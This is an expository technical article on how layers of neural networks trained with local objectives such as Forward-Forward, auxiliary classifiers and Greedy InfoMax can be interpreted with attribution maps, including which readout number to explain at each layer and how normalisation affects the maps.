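# Interpreting the hidden layers of neural networks trained with local objectives

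## How layers are trained with local objectives, and why inspect them

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable weights that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. It works in stages. Each stage, or layer, takes a list of numbers from the stage before it, multiplies that list by its own weights, and passes every result through a simple nonlinear function (the most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero). The numbers that come out are the layer's activations, and the full vector of activations for one input is the layer's representation of that input. In symbols, layer $\ell$ computes

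$$a_\ell = f(W_\ell\, a_{\ell-1}),$$

where $W_\ell$ holds the layer's weights and $a_0$ is the input itself. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, a layer slides small filters across the picture, so its activations form a stack of two-dimensional grids, or feature maps, one per filter. The layers between input and output are hidden layers. The training data give the right output for each example, but they do not say what a hidden layer's activations ought to be.

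Backpropagation is the standard way around that problem. The training program runs an example forward through the whole network, compares the output with the correct label, and computes one error number, the loss $L$. It then works backwards with the chain rule to find how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. For the first layer of a network with $n$ layers, the chain looks like this:

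$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_n}\cdot\frac{\partial a_n}{\partial a_{n-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial a_2}{\partial a_1}\cdot\frac{\partial a_1}{\partial W_1}.$$

Every factor except the last depends on the layers above. Training all the layers together in this way is end-to-end training.

With a local objective, each layer, or each small block of layers, has its own loss $L_\ell$, computed from that layer alone, and its weights change only to lower that loss. In code, the programmer detaches the activations before passing them to the next layer, which treats them as fixed data, so no error flows back. In *Closed-form feedback-free learning with forward projection*, O'Shea and Rajendran (2026) describe the difficulty as not knowing the best activity for a hidden neuron during training. Every local method therefore needs a substitute for this missing target, and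 the methods differ mainly in which substitute they use.

### The main local objectives

The most direct substitute is the label itself. An auxiliary classifier is a small classifier attached to a hidden layer, and the layer trains to make that classifier right. Gong, Li and Abdulla (2025), in *Mono-Forward*, use the plainest version, a single matrix $M_\ell$ per layer that turns activations into one score per class:

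$$g_\ell = a_\ell^\top M_\ell, \qquad L_\ell = -\log\frac{e^{g_{\ell,y}}}{\sum_c e^{g_{\ell,c}}},$$

where $y$ is the correct class. This is ordinary cross-entropy, the same loss that most end-to-end classifiers use at the output. In one training step the layer computes its activations, the matrix turns them into class scores, and the loss updates both $W_\ell$ and $M_\ell$. The detached activations then go to the next layer, which does the same. At test time the network can add up the class scores from all layers or use only the last layer's, in which case the other matrices are no longer needed.

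Geoffrey Hinton proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm in 2022. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on deliberately wrong data. A positive example is an input paired with its correct label, and a negative example is an input paired with a wrong one. For the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, as Adamson (2025), in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, describes, the label goes into the image itself: the first ten pixels of the black border stand for the ten classes, and the program lights one of them. Each layer then computes its goodness, the sum of its squared activations, and trains so that goodness lies above a threshold $\theta$ for positive examples and below it for negative ones:

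$$G_\ell = \sum_j a_{\ell,j}^2, \qquad L_\ell = \tfrac12\left[\log\left(1+e^{\theta-G_\ell^{+}}\right)+\log\left(1+e^{G_\ell^{-}-\theta}\right)\right].$$

A layer with activations (0, 2, 1) has a goodness of 5. With a threshold of 3, the term inside the brackets is about 0.13 for a positive example, and the weights hardly change. For a negative example, the term is about 2.13, and the update shrinks the activations.

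Before passing the activations to the next layer, the algorithm divides them by their length, so that (0, 2, 1) becomes roughly (0, 0.89, 0.45). Without this length normalisation, the next layer could just use the previous layer's goodness and learn nothing new. Because of this step, a Forward-Forward layer has two possible representations, one before normalisation and one after, and anyone who inspects the layer has to state which one they mean. To classify a new input, the network tries every label, adds up the goodness across layers for each, and picks the label with the highest total.

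Many later variants drop the negative pass. In *HCL-FF*, Yao, Chen and Kuo (2026) divide a layer's channels into one group per class, take each group's mean activation as that class's goodness, and apply cross-entropy to these goodness values. This brings Forward-Forward close to an auxiliary classifier. Gong and colleagues show the algebraic reason, which is that the goodness loss becomes cross-entropy over the goodness scores if each update compares the correct label with all the wrong labels instead of just one.

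Greedy InfoMax, which Sindy Löwe, Peter O'Connor and Bastiaan Veeling introduced in 2019, uses no labels. It splits a network into modules with no gradient between them, and trains each module to predict its own representation of one part of the input from its representation of another part. For an image, the parts are patches; for speech, they are moments in time. If $z_t$ is the module's representation of one part and $z_{t+k}$ that of a part $k$ steps further on, the loss is

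$$L = -\log\frac{\exp(z_{t+k}^\top B_k z_t)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z_j^\top B_k z_t)},$$

where $B_k$ is a learned matrix and the sum runs over the true continuation and a set of decoys drawn from elsewhere. The module lowers the loss by making the true continuation easy to pick out. Each module runs the same contest on the detached output of the module below. Since no label enters, such a module has no opinion about classes until someone fits a classifier to its output.

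Reconstruction is an older local objective. In a layer-wise autoencoder, a temporary decoder $D$ reconstructs the layer's input from its activations, and the layer and decoder are trained together to reduce $\lVert a_{\ell-1}-D(a_\ell)\rVert^2$. The decoder is then discarded, the layer's weights are frozen, and the next layer is trained on the new activations. Gong and colleagues note that practitioners typically fine-tuned the whole network by backpropagation afterwards. Findings from inspecting a layer before fine-tuning may no longer hold after it.

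Predictive coding, a theory from neuroscience, also asks each layer to predict the activity of the layer below, but all layers do so at once. The total error is

$$E=\tfrac12\sum_\ell\lVert a_{\ell-1}-f(V_\ell a_\ell)\rVert^2,$$

with $V_\ell$ the prediction weights. For each example the procedure first adjusts the hidden activations until $E$ settles, and only then takes a step on the weights. Each hidden activation appears in two terms of the sum, so information does pass down from the layer above. Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, accordingly lists predictive coding among the methods that keep a structured backward signal. The weight updates use only nearby quantities, but a layer trained this way does not have a local objective in the strict sense. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, describe a cheaper version without the settling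 loop, and class it with the locally supervised methods.

Two recent methods fix the target in advance. Forward Projection, from O'Shea and Rajendran, builds each layer's target from random projections of the layer's input and the label, then solves for the weights in one step by regression. It makes a single pass over the data and finishes each layer before starting the next. In *NoProp* (Li, Teh and Pascanu, 2026), each block learns on its own to remove noise from a noisy version of the label.

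### When a layer is finished

A layer's downstream layers are all the layers that come after it, including the final classifier. In end-to-end training, they influence how every layer before them is trained. The first layer's weights keep changing for as long as the final loss does, and those changes depend on downstream weights that are also changing. Inspecting the first layer halfway through training may therefore reveal a fault that later disappears, or miss one that develops later.

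With a strictly local objective, later layers don't influence how earlier layers learn, and Adamson's experiments on MNIST are consistent with this. Adamson trained Forward-Forward networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hidden layers, at two widths, from 30 random starting points each, and recorded the epoch at which each layer first reached 70% accuracy at telling positive from negative examples. Deeper layers reached this threshold later, but for a given width, a layer at a given depth took the same time regardless of how many layers were above it.

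Early inspection is worthwhile because a problem in one layer can be fixed before the rest of the network is trained. Suppose that most of the pneumonia cases in a set of chest X-rays come from one ward, and that the ward's scanner prints a small mark in the corner of each image. The mark is a confound, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. If the first layer responds strongly to that corner and will not change again, an inspector can stop, crop the images and retrain one layer. This takes much less work than fixing the problem after the network is complete. O'Shea and Rajendran make this argument for Forward Projection, where an expert can examine a hidden layer for confounding, or for lack of useful information, before the architecture above it is settled.

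How early a layer finishes training depends on the training schedule. Forward Projection and layer-wise autoencoders complete layers one at a time. Most Forward-Forward and auxiliary-classifier networks update all their layers on every batch, so a layer's input keeps shifting while the layers beneath it learn. Wu and colleagues analyse this effect for Forward-Forward training. Under their assumptions, each layer on its own converges steadily towards its best loss, but when all layers update together, the proof guarantees only that each layer gets within some distance of it. They leave open whether the remaining error is partly an artefact of the proof, though their experiments do show fast progress followed by a plateau. A layer has settled only when every layer below it has settled, so it makes sense to inspect the network from the bottom up, or to freeze the lower layers first.

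Some variants also let layers use information from higher layers. Yao and colleagues point to a collaborative form of Forward-Forward in which layers wait for a network-wide goodness signal. Their own method trains early layers on broad groups of classes (animals before cats, for example). In its main version, they derive those groups from a complete network trained beforehand, so the first layer's training target depends on that network even though no gradient passes between layers.

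These methods were mostly invented to reduce memory use, allow parallel training, or match the brain more closely, and inspection is a by-product. The memory argument, at least, is weaker than it looks. On a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, Chen's Forward-Forward network needed 7.90 GB and processed 138 images per second, while ordinary backpropagation, with each batch split in two, needed 4.18 GB and processed 157 images per second.

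### Attribution maps

Inspecting a layer requires a number to explain and a way to trace that number back to the input. A readout is a rule that turns a layer's activations into a number or a label prediction, such as an auxiliary classifier's score for "pneumonia" or the layer's goodness. We write $s(x)$ for the number the readout gives for input $x$. An attribution map, also called a saliency map, scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to $s(x)$. Three basic methods recur throughout the literature.

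The gradient method measures how fast $s$ changes when one pixel changes slightly, and uses $\partial s/\partial x_i$ as the score of pixel $i$. It takes one forward and one backward pass. The backward pass runs only through existing layers and changes no weights, so it is compatible with local training. The method's main weakness is that a slope describes only tiny changes. If $s = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ and $x=2$, the slope is zero, yet setting $x$ to 0 would take $s$ from 1 to 0. A common remedy is to multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, which helps in some cases, but here the product is still zero.

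Occlusion makes the large change directly, by covering a patch of the image with grey. The inspector runs the network again, records the drop $s(x)-s(x_{\text{covered}})$, and repeats this across the picture. Occlusion needs no gradients, so it also works on networks whose activation functions have no gradients, but it is slow. A 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches takes 196 extra forward passes. The fill colour also matters, since a grey square may resemble something the layer responds to. If two patches carry the same evidence, covering either alone may change nothing.

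Class activation maps work on the feature maps of a convolutional layer. Suppose that the readout averages each feature map $A^k$ over all positions and then takes a weighted sum, with weight $w_k^c$ for class $c$. Doing the weighted sum first gives a grid,

$$m_c(i,j)=\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij},$$

whose average is exactly the class score (apart from any constant term), so each position's share of the score is explicit. A widely used extension, Grad-CAM, handles other readouts by setting each weight to the average gradient of $s$ with respect to that feature map, and keeps only the positive part of the result. The map is as coarse as the layer's grid, and the inspector has to stretch it to lay it over the image.

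All three methods produce a map for any readout, even one from a layer that has learned almost nothing. It therefore helps to know how well these networks perform before looking at the maps.

### How accurate locally trained networks are

O'Shea and Rajendran compared seven training methods on matched architectures. The tasks in the table are to classify small greyscale pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), identify promoters among DNA sequences, detect signs of a heart attack in electrocardiograms (ECGs), and sort small colour photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10). Difference target propagation computes a target activation for each layer from the layer above. In the random-feature baseline, the hidden weights stay at their random starting values.

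| Test accuracy (%) | Fashion-MNIST | Promoters | ECG | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 88.4 | 87.4 | 94.9 | 54.8 |
| Forward Projection | 86.3 | 81.8 | 86.5 | 48.8 |
| Auxiliary classifiers | 83.1 | 79.7 | 86.1 | 48.4 |
| Forward-Forward | 85.6 | 75.3 | 69.4 | 13.1 |
| Predictive coding | 83.0 | 70.5 | 64.2 | 28.5 |
| Difference target propagation | 79.3 | 69.3 | 70.1 | 15.3 |
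| Random-feature baseline | 84.0 | 72.2 | 83.4 | 40.6 |

On CIFAR-10, Forward Projection and auxiliary classifiers score about eight points higher than the untrained hidden layers in the last row. The Forward-Forward network scores far below that baseline, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, so an attribution map from it would explain very little. Accuracy on the ECG task is harder to interpret because the classes are imbalanced. The test set has 721 normal recordings and 268 heart attacks, so labeling every recording normal would score 72.9%, more than Forward-Forward does. Yet Forward-Forward's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random heart attack above a random normal recording, is 89.3%. Its layers had learned a good deal about the disease, but its decision threshold was in the wrong place.

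The ranking of the best methods also depends on the measure. Forward Projection's lead over auxiliary classifiers on CIFAR-10 is within the variation between runs, and auxiliary classifiers have a higher AUC, 87.7% compared with 85.1%.

The results in the table are also far below what these methods, including backpropagation, can achieve. O'Shea and Rajendran used modest networks, early stopping and no data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the training images). Accuracy also depends heavily on architecture. Hinton's original Forward-Forward network reached about 59% on CIFAR-10 without convolutions. In *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks*, Yousefiramandi (2026) got 29.85% from plain Forward-Forward on a standard convolutional network, where backpropagation got 90.08%, but 89.03% from Forward-Forward on a network designed for it. Augmentation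 alone raised backpropagation's accuracy on that second network from 87.43% to 93.85%, so comparisons between papers with different training recipes are unreliable.

The next table therefore pairs each local result with the backpropagation result from the same paper. It also includes *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu, 2026), which extends goodness to cover correlations between channels. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, Tiny ImageNet has 200, and ImageNet-100 has 100 classes and much larger photographs.

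| Local / backpropagation (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 85.0 / 86.2 | 63.3 / 70.4 | – | – |
| Yao and colleagues | 91.7 / 94.0 | 70.1 / 76.7 | 48.5 / 64.4 | – |
| Chen | 91.3 / 93.7 | 67.3 / 73.2 | 48.2 / – | 49.4 / – |
| Jiang and colleagues | – | 70.8 / 70.2 | 50.3 / 54.2 | 73.0 / 87.6 |

The gap between local training and backpropagation is now a point or two on ten classes, and it grows on harder tasks. Local training comes out ahead in one case, on CIFAR-100, partly because the backpropagation baseline there is weak. Backpropagation scores three to six points higher in the papers by Chen and by Yao and colleagues. Chen's figures are somewhat high for both methods, because they come from the checkpoint that did best on the test set. Chen also tried to separate the effect of the number of classes from that of image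 difficulty by training on the same CIFAR-100 images with 20 broad labels and with 100 fine ones. The gap was 7.99 points with the broad labels and 11.35 with the fine ones, though neither run had converged.

Gong and colleagues tested whether locality itself explains Forward-Forward's lower accuracy, using small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. Forward-Forward scored 48.8%, compared with 58.9% for backpropagation. Keeping the goodness objective but letting the error flow through the whole network raised accuracy to only 53.7%, while auxiliary classifiers, which are still strictly local, reached 58.3%. So in that setting most of the shortfall came from the goodness objective. That result doesn't carry over completely to convolutional networks, where the same auxiliary classifiers trail backpropagation by seven points on CIFAR-100.

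Much of the remaining gap closes if backpropagation runs inside blocks of several layers. Jiang and colleagues raise ImageNet-100 accuracy from 73.0% to 84.0% by training a 16-layer network as four blocks of four. *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026) cites a 152-layer block-wise network that reaches 95.52% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.37% for its own 17-layer network, which uses no backward pass. Training in blocks leaves fewer points to inspect, because the four-block network has only four places where a separately trained unit ends and has its own readout, compared with sixteen in the strictly layer-wise version.

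## Choosing which number to explain at a hidden layer

An attribution map explains a single number. At the output of a classifier, the choice of number is easy because the network produces one score per class and the inspector picks a class. A hidden layer produces a vector, often with hundreds of unlabeled entries. The inspector has to choose a readout that reduces this vector to one number, and two reasonable choices can give very different maps of the same layer and image. Local training helps because it computes a number for every layer as part of the loss. That number is usually the place to start, though it isn't always the one that affects the next layer.

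### Class scores

With an auxiliary classifier, the natural choice is the logit for one class, which is the classifier's score before the softmax, so $s(x)=g_{\ell,c}$. The map then shows which parts of the image push the layer's activations towards class $c$, as the layer's own classifier weighs them. The logit is better than the softmax probability. The probability can rise just because evidence for another class has disappeared, and its gradient nearly vanishes when the classifier is confident. To find out why a layer favours one class over another, the inspector can explain the difference $g_{\ell,c}-g_{\ell,c'}$, which is the log of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities.

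Several recent Forward-Forward variants also give each layer its own class logits, so ordinary class maps apply to them. In the network of Yao and colleagues, where each class has its own group of $C'$ channels, the map needs no gradients. The inspector averages the feature maps in the group,

$$m_c(i,j) = \frac{1}{C'}\sum_{k\in \text{group } c} A^k_{ij},$$

and the mean of this grid is exactly the layer's score for class $c$. Yao and colleagues show these grids for an example photograph from CIFAR-10. At layers 4 and 8 they are diffuse, and several classes respond. By layers 12 and 16 they are more localised and strongly favour the correct class.

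The early layers of that network train on broad groups of classes. Their goodness loss constrains only the average score of each group, so the group average is the number to explain. A difference between the maps of two classes in the same group may mean nothing.

At each layer, Jiang and colleagues compute a vector of averaged squared activations, which a learned matrix turns into logits. The simplest class-map formula doesn't apply because the activations are squared. But apart from a constant, each logit is still a weighted sum over positions, so each position's contribution can be read directly from the sum.

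### What goodness measures

A layer in the original form of Forward-Forward has a single score, its goodness, rather than a score for each class. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes each layer as a small network with one hidden layer and a single output, whose output weights are all equal and never change. The output is a score for whether the input is a positive example. When the input includes a label, this means whether the image and label belong together.

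Why should the sum of squares be a good score for that? Giannitrapani and Frezza (2026), in *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective*, derive conditions under which it is the best possible one. Let $z$ be the layer's $d$ values before the ReLU. Suppose that $z$ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and the same spread in every direction, and that the spread is $\sigma_+$ for positive examples and a smaller $\sigma_-$ for negative ones. The log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable $z$ is for a positive example than for a negative one, is then

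$$\log\frac{p(z\mid +)}{p(z\mid -)} = \frac12\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_-^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma_+^2}\right)\lVert z\rVert^2 + \frac d2\log\frac{\sigma_-^2}{\sigma_+^2}.$$

The squared length $\lVert z\rVert^2$ is the only part that depends on the example, so it carries all the evidence that $z$ can give. The best threshold is the squared length at which the ratio favours neither side:

$$\theta = \frac{d\,\log(\sigma_+^2/\sigma_-^2)}{1/\sigma_-^2-1/\sigma_+^2}.$$

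With 100 units, $\sigma_-^2=1$ and $\sigma_+^2=2$, the average squared length is 100 for negative examples and 200 for positive ones. The threshold is about 139, and each additional unit of squared length adds 0.25 to the log ratio. On this account, a goodness map divides up the evidence that an example is positive.

In practice the layer computes goodness after the ReLU, which sets the negative values of $z$ to zero. Goodness still tends to rise with the spread, but it is noisier. With 64 units and $\sigma_+$ 15% larger than $\sigma_-$, the AUC falls from 0.87 to 0.76.

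Trained layers fit the assumptions badly. Giannitrapani and Frezza trained three-layer convolutional networks to tell clean photographs from distorted ones and found that average goodness was only 4% to 24% higher for positive examples than for negative ones, and 1% to 2% higher when the distortions were mild. The activations had heavier tails than a Gaussian and varied mostly along a few directions. Positive and negative examples differed more in the pattern of activity across units than in its overall scale. If the spread is allowed to differ by direction, the same derivation gives a more general score, $z^\top(\Sigma_-^{-1}-\Sigma_+^{-1})z$, where $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the covariance matrices of the two populations. At the first layer, using this score instead of goodness raised the AUC from 0.616 to 0.715, so the layer held usable information that goodness did not capture.

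Goodness measured as a sum of squares ignores how activity is distributed across neurons. As *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) points out, a layer with a few very active neurons can have the same goodness as one with many moderately active neurons. Jiang and colleagues object that the sum also ignores which channels are active together.

The main problem for attribution is the small gap in goodness between positive and negative examples. The ratio is 1.04, so an average negative example has 96% of the goodness of an average positive one, and a raw goodness map mostly reflects activity that would be present in either case. The negatives in this experiment were blurred, noisy or compressed images. The gap may be wider when negatives are images with wrong labels, but the same problem arises whenever a strong pattern in the image excites the layer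 regardless of the label.

The size of the scores is also hard to interpret. Many Forward-Forward networks train with a pairwise loss, $\log(1+e^{G^--G^+})$, which depends only on the gap between negative and positive goodness. Multiplying a layer's weights by $\lambda$ multiplies that gap by $\lambda^2$, so once positive goodness exceeds negative goodness, scaling up the weights is enough to lower the loss. With this loss, Giannitrapani and Frezza found that positive goodness in the fastest-growing layer rose over ten epochs by a median factor of 119 to 217, depending on the dataset. With Hinton's fixed-threshold loss, it rose by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.8. Goodness maps from different layers or epochs therefore need rescaling before they can be compared.

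### The difference between two candidate labels

When the label is part of the input, a Forward-Forward network classifies by comparing goodness across labels. One layer's contribution to the choice between labels $y$ and $y'$ is

$$\Delta G = G_\ell(x,y)-G_\ell(x,y').$$

Under the likelihood-ratio account, the threshold and the constant term cancel in this subtraction. Gong and colleagues use a version of the loss that compares the correct label with every wrong one. With that loss, $\Delta G$ is exactly the log of the ratio of the two softmax probabilities.

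A small example shows what the subtraction does to a map. One unit has activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(p+l)$, where $p$ is an image pixel and $l$ is a label pixel. Another unit responds only to a second image pixel $q$. Let $p=1$ and $q=3$, with $l=1$ for the correct label and $l=0$ for the wrong one. The goodness is $4+9=13$ with the correct label and $1+9=10$ with the wrong one.

| Gradient times input | $p$ | $l$ | $q$ |
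|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness, correct label | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Goodness, wrong label | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Difference | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Pixel $q$ dominates both goodness maps but doesn't affect which label the network chooses. Pixel $p$ stays in the difference map because it adds more goodness when it is paired with the correct label.

The difference map takes two forward and two backward passes, and it depends on the choice of $y'$. The runner-up label is usually the most informative choice. Plain goodness is the better number to explain when the question is about positive versus negative examples, as in a network trained to separate clean images from distorted ones.

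Neither number necessarily contributes to the network's prediction. *Training convolutional neural networks with the Forward–Forward Algorithm* (Scodellaro, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) follows Hinton in leaving the first layer out of the goodness total at test time. By default, though, it classifies with a linear classifier fitted to the later layers' activations instead of with goodness, so the class score to explain is that classifier's logit.

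### What normalisation does to a goodness map

Because of length normalisation, a goodness map can explain something the next layer never receives.

Suppose that two ReLU units have weights (2, 0) and (0, 1), and that the input is (1, 1). The activations are (2, 1) and the goodness is 5. The next layer receives only the normalised vector $u = (2,1)/\sqrt5 \approx (0.894, 0.447)$. Doubling the input raises the goodness to 20 and leaves $u$ unchanged. The maps differ just as sharply:

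| Number explained | Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness | Gradient times input | 8 | 2 |
| First entry of $u$ | Gradient times input | 0.179 | −0.179 |
| First entry of $u$ | Gradient times input, length held constant | 0.894 | 0 |
| First entry of $u$ | Occlusion (set the pixel to 0) | 0.894 | −0.106 |

In the goodness map, both pixels count in favour and the first counts four times as much. For the first entry of $u$, the two pixels have equal and opposite scores. They have to cancel, because scaling both pixels by the same factor doesn't change $u$. (If the layer has biases, the scores still cancel exactly at the activations, but not at the pixels.)

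*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves a general form of this for LayerNorm, a related step that also subtracts the mean. The gradient-times-input scores below the normalisation add up to only a fraction $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+v)$ of the scores above it, where $v$ is the variance of the activations and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The paper fixes this by treating the divisor as a constant during the backward pass, which takes one extra call in the code. In the example, this gives (0.894, 0), which adds up to the entry's value. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that a similar rule works for RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square and so differs from length normalisation only by a constant factor.

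Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one, has the same problem if the baseline is all zeros. *LibraGrad* (2024) proves that its total attribution through LayerNorm also approaches zero as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, for any fixed number of steps. The normalised vector reaches its final value almost as soon as the path leaves zero, and the steps miss this change.

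With the length held constant, the map shows each component's direct contribution before normalisation makes the components compete. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes this competition as zero-sum, with a stronger component shrinking all the others. An inspector often wants the direct contribution, but the map then omits the effects of competition. In the example, it misses that removing pixel 2 raises the first entry from 0.894 to 1. The ordinary gradient map gets the sign of that effect right but badly understates the importance of pixel 1. Occlusion is the safest check when the layer is small enough to allow it.

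Networks differ in how much useful information they lose when the length is removed. Gong and colleagues stress that normalisation discards the length even when it helps to predict the label. Yao and colleagues measured the loss by fitting a linear classifier to the last layer's features before and after normalisation. For DeeperForward, an earlier 17-layer Forward-Forward network, accuracy fell from 84.46% to 76.93% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.38% to 35.47% on CIFAR-100. For Yao and colleagues' own network, whose loss also trains the normalised features directly, accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-10 (91.93% to 91.91%) and fell by less than two points on CIFAR-100. A goodness map of DeeperForward therefore partly describes information that later layers don't receive. This is much less of a problem in the newer network.

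Some variants instead use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using statistics from the whole batch. This partly preserves the length of an individual example's activation vector, so the goodness map describes something that the next layer receives. Checking which normalisation a network uses therefore helps in choosing the number to explain.

### Similarity scores

Layers trained without labels, such as autoencoders and Greedy InfoMax modules, have neither class scores nor goodness. For these, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, propose the dot product of the representation with itself. One copy stays fixed at the value for the image under inspection, and the other varies with the input $\tilde x$:

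$$s(\tilde x) = a(x)^\top a(\tilde x).$$

This sum gives more weight to more active units and none to silent ones. For attribution methods whose scores add up to the explained number, the scores add up to $\lVert a(x)\rVert^2$, which is the layer's goodness, minus a constant for the baseline. In the two-unit example, gradient times input gives (4, 1), exactly half the goodness map, because only one of the two copies varies. In a Forward-Forward layer, then, the label-free map adds no information to a gradient-based goodness map and also does not account for normalisation.

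Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the score on a denoising autoencoder for handwritten digits, a recurrent autoencoder for heartbeats and a contrastive network for CIFAR-10. Hiding the highest-scoring pixels or time steps moved the representation much further than hiding random ones. They also compared four digit encoders, trained to reconstruct, to denoise, to fill in missing parts and to classify. The correlations between the encoders' maps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, so the training objective strongly affects the map even when the images are the same.

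Self-similarity counts any change in the representation, which is a weakness. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, object that some of those changes lead towards regions of the representation space that correspond to no meaningful image. Replacing the dot product with the cosine, which ignores length, also makes the plain gradient method fail. A vector's cosine with itself is already at its maximum of 1, so the gradient is zero everywhere and the map is blank. Cosine self-similarity therefore needs occlusion, or gradients taken along a path that starts from a different input.

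Lin and colleagues compare the image with two chosen sets instead, a corpus $\mathcal C$ of examples of interest and a foil $\mathcal F$ of contrasting examples:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal C}\cos\big(a(x),a(x')\big)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal F|}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal F}\cos\big(a(x),a(x')\big).$$

The corpus might be X-rays with pneumonia and the foil X-rays without it. The score equals the dot product of the normalised vector $u(x)$ with a fixed direction that points from the average foil example towards the average corpus example. The score is a good choice for explaining what a Forward-Forward layer passes on, because it depends only on $u(x)$, which is the next layer's input.

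To test their maps, Lin and colleagues started from a blurred image, restored pixels in order of importance, and tracked a classifier's probability for the correct class. On bone X-rays with Integrated Gradients, the average probability during restoration was 0.81 for the corpus score and 0.63 for self-similarity. On CIFAR-10, self-similarity was slightly higher, at 0.40 to 0.39. The comparison gives the corpus score an advantage because the corpus identifies the target class. However, results were similar for any corpus of 20 or more labelled images, and even a single image could work well.

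A contrastive score follows the same idea but takes its comparison from the training loss. For a Greedy InfoMax module, the score is $s=-L$, where $L$ is the module's loss for one pair of image parts. The map shows what makes the true continuation easy to tell from the decoys. This is the right number for finding out what the module learned from its own task, such as whether it matches patches by object or just by background colour. The map changes with the decoys, so the inspector should keep them fixed across images. The same applies to the contrastive loss that Yao and colleagues add to each Forward-Forward layer, where the decoys are other images in the batch.

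Sometimes the question concerns two particular images, such as why a layer places a patient's scan so close to another patient's. The number is then $a(x)^\top a(x')$. A map of one image can't explain it fully, because a feature contributes only if the other image has something that matches. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, therefore score pairs of features, one from each image. In its simplest form, their method (BiLRP) computes a gradient-times-input map $r_m$ for every unit $m$ in both images and combines them:

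$$R_{ii'}=\sum_m r_{m,i}(x)\;r_{m,i'}(x').$$

In ReLU networks without biases, the pair scores add up to the dot product. The full version replaces the gradient maps with a more stable backward rule because gradients become noisy in deep networks. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) applies BiLRP to unsupervised models. Because two images of $d$ pixels have $d^2$ pairs, it groups pixels into patches and leaves out pairs with scores near zero.

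### Single units and probes

The simplest number to explain is one unit's activation, $s(x)=a_{\ell,j}(x)$. Its map shows what drives that unit in that image, but the unit may not represent anything a person would recognise. Crabbé and van der Schaar studied a favourable case, autoencoders trained to encourage each unit to track a separate factor such as position or size, and the maps were still hard to interpret. A unit's map could highlight the inside of one square and only the edges of a similar one, and several units' maps often highlighted the same place. Stronger pressure towards separate factors was only weakly associated with less overlap between units' maps for handwritten digits (a rank correlation of −0.15), and was associated with more overlap for simple shapes (0.43). A single unit is worth explaining only once there is other evidence of what it responds to.

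A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that the inspector trains on a finished layer's frozen activations. Its logit $s(x)=w_c^\top a_\ell(x)+b_c$ works with every training method, and for labels that weren't used to train the layer, such as the ward an X-ray came from. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) fitted this kind of probe, a linear head, to finished image networks whose contrastive training leaves them without class scores, and made Grad-CAM maps of its logits. These maps were generally more faithful to the network's behaviour and more stable under small changes to the image than maps from networks trained with cross-entropy, but they differed less from class to class.

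A probe map explains the layer and the probe together. The weights $w_c$ come from training the probe, and they may rely on a faint feature that the layer's own loss barely rewarded. A probe is therefore the best choice for finding out what information is available in a layer, but it is a poor guide to what the layer's objective favoured. In a Forward-Forward network, the probe should use the normalised activations if the aim is to learn what information is available to the next layer. Finding out whether later layers use that information requires examining the finished network.

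The table lists the number to try first for each training method.

| Training method | Number to explain first | What the map shows | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary classifier | Logit for one class, or the difference between two | Evidence for the class, as the layer's classifier weighs it | Probe, for labels outside the training task |
| Forward-Forward, label in the input | Difference in goodness between two labels | What favours one label over the other at this layer | Corpus score on the normalised vector, for what is passed on |
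| Forward-Forward, real against distorted inputs | Goodness | Evidence that the input is a positive example | Corpus score on the normalised vector |
| Forward-Forward with class scores at each layer | Class score, or group score in layers trained on broad groups | Evidence for the class or group | Probe on the normalised vector |
| Greedy InfoMax | Contrastive score with fixed decoys | What identifies the true continuation | Corpus score or probe, for questions about classes |
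| Layer-wise autoencoder | Dot product of the representation with itself | What shapes the representation as a whole | Corpus score or probe |
| Predictive coding | Logit of a probe | What label information is available | Dot product of the representation with itself |
| Forward Projection | Logit of a probe | What label information is available | Dot product of the representation with itself |
| NoProp | The block's estimate of the label, for one class and a fixed noise sample | What moves the estimate towards the class | Probe |

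## Making attribution maps for Forward-Forward and auxiliary-classifier layers

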